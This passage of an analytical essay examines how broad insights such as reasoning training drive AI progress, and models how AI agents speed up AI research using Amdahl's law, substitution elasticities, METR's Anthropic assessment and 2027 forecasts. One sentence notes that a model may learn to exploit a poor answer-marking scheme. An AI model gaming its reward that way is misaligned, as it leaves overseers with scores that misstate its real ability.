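The second broad insight came in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers had long trained language models to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its successful behaviour more likely.

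DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a version of the method in January 2025. In simplified form, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the parameters in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log pᵢ,

where r̄ is the average reward, pᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the model, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise it fastest. If four of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever the good attempts had in common, such as checking a result before moving on. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

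AlphaGo Zero also learned from the results of its own attempts, but it started with no prior training, while a reasoning model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The success of reasoning models therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's point that human knowledge was unnecessary.

OpenAI's figures show that the gains were uneven. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. Each model had one attempt per question.

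| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% |

MMLU scores had little room to improve, but o1 still made about a third fewer errors there, compared with nearly three quarters fewer on AIME. Factual recall improved less. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the early version of o1 scored about 43% and GPT-4o about 38%. People who compared these two models' answers strongly preferred the early o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

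We would expect this pattern if the gain is largest where a program can check the answer. We can't tell from it how far the skill spreads beyond the training problems, because OpenAI didn't publish a list of them.

Weaker versions came first here too. In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems if a prompt asks them to write out their steps, and others trained models on the models' own successful solutions.

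### A jump or a steeper slope

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that help separate this effect from better pretraining. Pretraining is measured by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

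| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with almost no change in loss. On Epoch AI's similar scale, the top score has recently taken about a year to rise that much. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but scored well below o3. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, although OpenAI may have changed other things between these models.

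One company's models, then, showed something like a jump. The industry record mostly shows a steeper slope, which nearly doubled in 2024, as mentioned earlier. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist traced that change to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

nostalgebraist asked whether the later change was simply the same insight reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. The rival explanation is that AI coding tools had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. The timing alone can't decide between them, but two separate doublings at two companies look quite different from an industry that has doubled its speed twice.

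A one-off insight can change the rate of progress because companies keep extending it. They can add training problems, write new programs to check answers and spend more on each training run. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the training that turned its existing model into a reasoning model, compared with roughly $6 million for the original. Reinforcement learning was such a small share of the budget that there was plenty of room to spend more on it.

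Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models also cost more to run. In the benchmark study described earlier, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency generally improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress, and the 352-fold gain from the transformer equals a little over three years. Both are well short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

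Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relayed a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply noted that the strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

The statement is about how much of the growth came from algorithms, not how many ideas were behind it, so it supports neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. Algorithms and computation are also hard to credit separately if the value of an algorithm depends on the amount of computation. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

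### How the predictions fared

Yudkowsky was right that simple, general designs could replace many specialised ones, and Hanson's expectation that most of the value would come from specific tools looks weaker than it did in 2017. But Hanson's main objection was to the claim that one team could leave the rest of the world behind, and that hasn't happened. Google published the transformer, and other companies built on it. DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first. So far, broad insights have spread among competitors quickly enough to limit anyone's lead.

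Christiano was right about the weaker versions, but did worse on one explicit forecast. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano initially put it below 4%. Experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that outcome at least four times the probability Christiano initially did, which is some evidence in his favor, but only from a single event. Christiano had extrapolated from the theorem-proving programs of the time, and a different kind of system succeeded.

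### When one insight moves many tasks

The cases suggest a way to predict how far an insight will reach. Suppose that a share s of all tasks depends on one learner, meaning a single trained model or a common design for such models. An insight improves that learner. Of the tasks that depend on it, a share u benefits without further work, and the gain on each of those is g(C) at the computation C that people can afford. The immediate change in an equally weighted average is then

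s × u × g(C).

If 80 of 100 tasks use the same learner, and an improvement to it immediately raises scores on 40 of them by ten points, the average across all 100 rises by 4 points. The total rise could reach 8 points after people adapt the other 40 tasks that use the learner.

A large effect therefore requires many tasks to share a learner. In 2017 they mostly did not. AlphaGo Zero used a type of network developed for image recognition, translation used a different type, and each task had its own trained model. The transformer helped create a shared learner, but slowly, as one field after another adopted it. Images took about three years. By 2024 a single model could answer questions about mathematics, programming and science, so one round of reasoning training could improve all three.

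The insight must also improve the learner itself, not just exploit a feature of one task as the attack on Nimbus did. The transformer clearly qualifies because attention works on any list of numbers. Reasoning training qualifies with a reservation. It changes a general model by training it on particular problems, and the small gains in factual recall and writing suggest that it helps less on tasks that are less like those problems.

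The two cases differ from LLL in how they are adapted to new uses. LLL needed a new lattice for each use and took decades to spread. A transformer needs almost no change for code, some for images and a great deal for proteins. Reasoning training needs a supply of problems and a reliable way to mark the answers. Mathematics and programming had both in 2024. For legal advice or management, somebody has to build the marking scheme first, and a model may learn to exploit a poor one.

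Finally, the computation has to exist already. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, while doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. The appendix also offers another reading of the evidence, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they were working at ever larger scales. With fixed computation, they might have found different ones.

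The transformer met this condition only in part. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already worth a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017, but most of its later value came only with more chips. Reasoning training met the condition much better because companies could run it on hardware they already owned.

A forecaster also has to check how much computation an estimate of g assumes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient on this year's larger training run but only 2.5 times as efficient on last year's. The difference is small if a company measures every few months, as Davidson guesses most do, but it was very large over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied. At 10^16 operations, they estimate a total saving since 2012 of only about 20-fold.

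## AI research in 2025 and 2026: one problem or many

People discovered the transformer and reasoning training by doing AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so if they suddenly became much better at it, progress on every other task could speed up. Whether a narrow improvement could cause that speedup depends on how the tasks within research combine.

### The tasks within research

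Epoch AI's classification divides AI research into six phases, which are deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing badly written web pages from the training text would make models better at mathematics. They first decide whether the idea deserves time and computation, then design a fair comparison. They write the code, train one model on each version of the text, and watch for crashes and subtler faults. Finally, they work out whether the difference in scores is real and tell their colleagues.

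OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps. It sorts the agents' output into those phases. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more code and doing more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

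That share is weak evidence about ability, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. OpenAI does confirm that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also points out that a failure in any part of the process can hold up the rest, so the process may follow something closer to a weakest-link rule than an average.

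### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In the method it described in September, an AI classifier goes through the agents' sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and looks for evidence of the outcome. The analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear. On 18 November the company published new estimates with an updated method, in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as listed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

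| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could greatly affect the success rate. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the share of easy tasks rose from a fifth in March to half in October, the success rate would rise from 24% to 45% without any improvement in the agents. The bias could also run the other way. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would hide part of any real improvement.

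Success also varied widely by kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The average of the two rates is 52%, but if a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time.

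In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agent activity has grown faster than success rates. By October, agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that running time shows little about output quality.

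### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents have made their most impressive gains where the goal is fixed and a computer can score the result. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind applied it to the software that trains its Gemini models. It sped up one kernel, a small program that does a heavily used calculation on a chip, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

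The gap between those two figures has a simple explanation. If the kernel took up a fraction f of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f.

For this to equal 1%, f must be about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of the training time. (One percent of a large training run is still worth a lot of money.)

Anthropic gives each new model a similar task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024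 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic let a group of Claude agents choose their own experiments on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

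Choosing what to do next is harder to test because there is no agreed right answer. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

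Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so those figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. The 13-point gap between the two models is more useful. With 129 moments, it is about two standard errors if the two results are independent, so there was probably some improvement, but its size is very uncertain. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, not whether the investigation was worth starting.

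### Why the last bottleneck matters most

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in a discussion of parallel computing, applies to any fixed list of jobs that people do one after another. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast, including the coding, monitoring and routine analysis. The other 20%, mostly decisions about what to try, stays as slow as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28 (8 + 20), so research is 3.6 times as fast. The work that AI hasn't sped up now takes 71% of the time. If AI then makes that work ten times as fast too, the project takes ten days, and research is ten times as fast as at the start.

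The last step multiplied the overall speed by 2.8. If the same improvement had come first, while everything else was still slow, it would have multiplied the speed by only 1.2. An equally weighted average of test scores on the tasks would rise by the same amount in both cases. A jump on one narrow task can therefore greatly speed up research as a whole if that task is the last remaining bottleneck, even though a benchmark average may hardly rise.

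Bottlenecks of this kind have already appeared. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the real productivity gain. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck there. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

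### When one task can stand in for another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task. Real researchers can adapt. If experiments become cheap, they can try ten ideas instead of thinking for a week about which one is best. Economists describe this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when their relative prices change. For two equally weighted tasks with performance x and y, a standard formula is

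output = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Both tasks start at 1, and then one of them improves 100-fold.

| How the tasks combine | σ | Output after the 100-fold gain | Output if the gain were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (a plain average) | infinite | 50.5 | unlimited |
| Cobb–Douglas, √(xy) | 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| Slight complements | 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| Stronger complements | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
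| Weakest link | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under a best-shot rule, the limit as ρ goes to infinity, output would be 100. So the same improvement on the same task can multiply output by anything from 1 (no change) to 100.

The row for σ = 0.9 shows much of why this is hard to measure. After a 100-fold gain, output is 7.5, similar to the 10 under Cobb–Douglas. But output at σ = 0.9 can never exceed 512, while Cobb–Douglas has no upper limit. Nobody can tell from small improvements whether there is a ceiling, or where it is.

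### Labour and compute

The most important pair of inputs to AI research is probably labour and compute (computing power). Researchers have to test most ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI supplied almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the elasticity would determine how much progress could speed up.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' compute per researcher changed as the price of compute changed relative to wages. One version of their analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. Another gave a value close to zero, which would mean that extra labour could hardly make up for a shortage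 of compute.

The two versions differ in what they count as a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 400 times as much per researcher. The elasticity is then 2.6, since 400 is about 10^2.6. Now suppose that a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, and that those models have also become 400 times larger. Each researcher then runs the same number of experiments as before, even though the price of an experiment has risen 40-fold. The elasticity is zero, because companies haven't replaced experiments with labour.

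The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether small experiments are good enough. The transformer is a reason to doubt that they are, because its advantage over older designs was much larger at large scales. AlphaEvolve's kernel supports the other side, since a quick test on a few chips can show whether a kernel is faster. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a large AI workforce could work around a compute shortage for some time by choosing better experiments and running them at a smaller scale. No data cover the case that matters most, in which labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. The sample is also small, at four companies over ten years, and the method assumes they bought the cheapest workable mix of staff and chips.

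OpenAI's experience suggests that its researchers always have uses for more compute than they have. In August 2026 the company restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models expanded to take up about 85% of the freed capacity.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI offers a further hint. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If output follows a Cobb–Douglas formula with weights summing to one, those answers imply a weight of about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for people. Either cut would then lower output by about 19%, which implies that the agents raise it by only about 23%. The question was hypothetical and the calculation is crude, but the result is much lower than most claims about how much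 agents speed up research.

### A measured acceleration

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

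*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

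Still, this is better evidence than people's own estimates of their productivity. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

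Even if the fourfold figure were right, it wouldn't show how labour and compute combine. With equal weights, four times as much labour would make research 2 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas and 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5. METR's range includes both. The two assumptions give similar answers now and would diverge widely only if AI labour grew much more.

### An average of many skills

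Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defends something close to the averaging view. It argues that "eureka" moments are rare in AI and that researchers make most of their progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, each skill AI acquires should speed up research a little, and AI can be useful without brilliant judgement.

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also stressed that research requires a variety of skills, and much more than abstract reasoning. But they concluded from this that AI will probably automate a large part of the rest of the economy before it can fully replace researchers. The two arguments are compatible, because AI could speed up research early by doing many of its tasks and still take a long time to learn the rest.

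Progress in 2025 supports this view. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring a leap in programming ability, but reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they brought somewhat faster progress and no very large jumps. The length of task that models could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

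METR's assessment also offers some support. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. But people were still supplying the missing judgement, and Amdahl's law allows a doubling once half of the work takes almost no time. Progress could look the same so far even if judgement were about to become the bottleneck.

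### One skill that holds up the rest

The usual candidate for such a bottleneck is research taste, the ability to guess which untested ideas are worth trying. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in taste and judgement. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model before GPT-6.2 Astra.

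Taste could matter more as other work becomes easier. When a team can write the code for a hundred experiments in a day but has the compute to run only five, its results depend heavily on which five it picks. Planning makes up very little of the agents' output, which is consistent with this, but the plans may simply be short.

Coey doubts that taste will be the *last* skill AI acquires, because AI has steadily caught up on other abilities that human evolution favoured, such as recognising faces and producing language, and scientific intuition may be another. Coey suggests that AI might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 while remaining worse than the best people at selling business software. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test is consistent with taste improving at roughly the pace of other skills. OpenAI's interviewees also said that the company's agent Codex had helped generate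 key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Rare discoveries

If a few discoveries, such as the transformer, matter far more than everything else, the value of research depends mainly on its best result. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, bases its forecasts on this idea. In its slow scenario, AI needs several more breakthroughs as important as the transformer or reasoning models, and they arrive only once every few years. AI helps researchers look for them about twice as fast but doesn't find any itself. The essay predicts that a fast path to AGI would require at least one such breakthrough a year.

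Under a best-shot rule, many attempts can make up for low quality. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is a breakthrough. A company that tests 1,000 ideas a year has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, and a company that tests 10,000 has about a 63% chance. An agent that is usually wrong could still be extremely valuable if a company can run thousands of copies and recognise the one success. Coey makes a similar point about scientific work whose results are easy to check, since a single correct proof is enough.

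Checking a new idea for training AI often takes a lot of compute, because the benefit may appear only at a large scale. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 ideas, of which one is a breakthrough, and a preliminary test that takes little compute always passes the breakthrough but also passes 1% of the others. If the company has enough compute for ten full-scale tests, it can test only ten of the roughly 101 remaining candidates, which gives it about a 10% chance of including the breakthrough. A better preliminary test that passed 0.1% of the bad ideas would leave about 11 candidates and raise the chance to about 91%. So if progress depends on rare discoveries and compute is scarce, the ability to recognise a good idea can become the bottleneck.

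The AI solutions to famous open problems in 2026 show that models can make important discoveries, which the essay's slow scenario did not include. These solutions are weaker evidence about discoveries in AI research, because a proof is usually much easier to check than a new training method. Even in mathematics, checking takes work. The day after OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

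### What the forecast for 2027 assumes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions five days after METR published its assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. The member who expected this soonest had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

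The biggest reason was METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues took to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives about the same figure, since 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate is 1.72. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to extrapolate.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
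| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each added index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on Anthropic's data and all extend recent trends.

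The forecast depends heavily on whether research ability is one skill or many. Extrapolating research taste makes sense if one skill underlies the rest and improves steadily. In the typical run of the full model that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's taste had already reached the level of a median researcher in September 2026. If replacing researchers instead requires many different skills, the date depends on the one AI is slowest to acquire, and quick progress on the others could be misleading. By Anthropic's measure, for example, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but the last tenth of that work could be far harder to automate than the first.

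If rare discoveries matter most, a trend is a poor guide to the date, because one new idea could bring it forward by a year and the lack of one could delay it by several.

The forecasters themselves raised some of the doubts. They published quickly because the topic was urgent, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed. Even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprise is a reason to revise the model, but also to suspect that the measurement is too high. METR's figure for all companies is 1.4, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives a speed-up of only about 1.3.

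Earlier in 2026, Todd listed several rival explanations for Anthropic's apparent acceleration. The company might have been catching up after a slow period, increased its training compute unusually fast, or found training methods that improve general skill at long tasks. Todd doubted that AI was already speeding up research enough to explain the acceleration. METR's later work makes the compute explanation unlikely and attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI. But METR also thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, and if Anthropic was partly catching up, that would help explain why the figure for all companies together is lower.

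Critics have objected to the group's choice of curve before. Its older forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, and in the version they criticized, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten times the length of the first, so the model predicts unlimited ability by a fixed date almost regardless of where AI starts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people strongly disagree about such curves and that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months. This method avoids predicting unlimited ability by a fixed date, but it depends on a speed-up that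 is hard to measure.

The limits on compute matter more for what happens after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited research labour could only double the pace of progress at a given level of compute, and the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up would require 5.7 times as much labour. At an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling would be 512 times the old pace. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against a ceiling as low as twice the old pace. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR they had seen "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute by itself to the most important parts of training.
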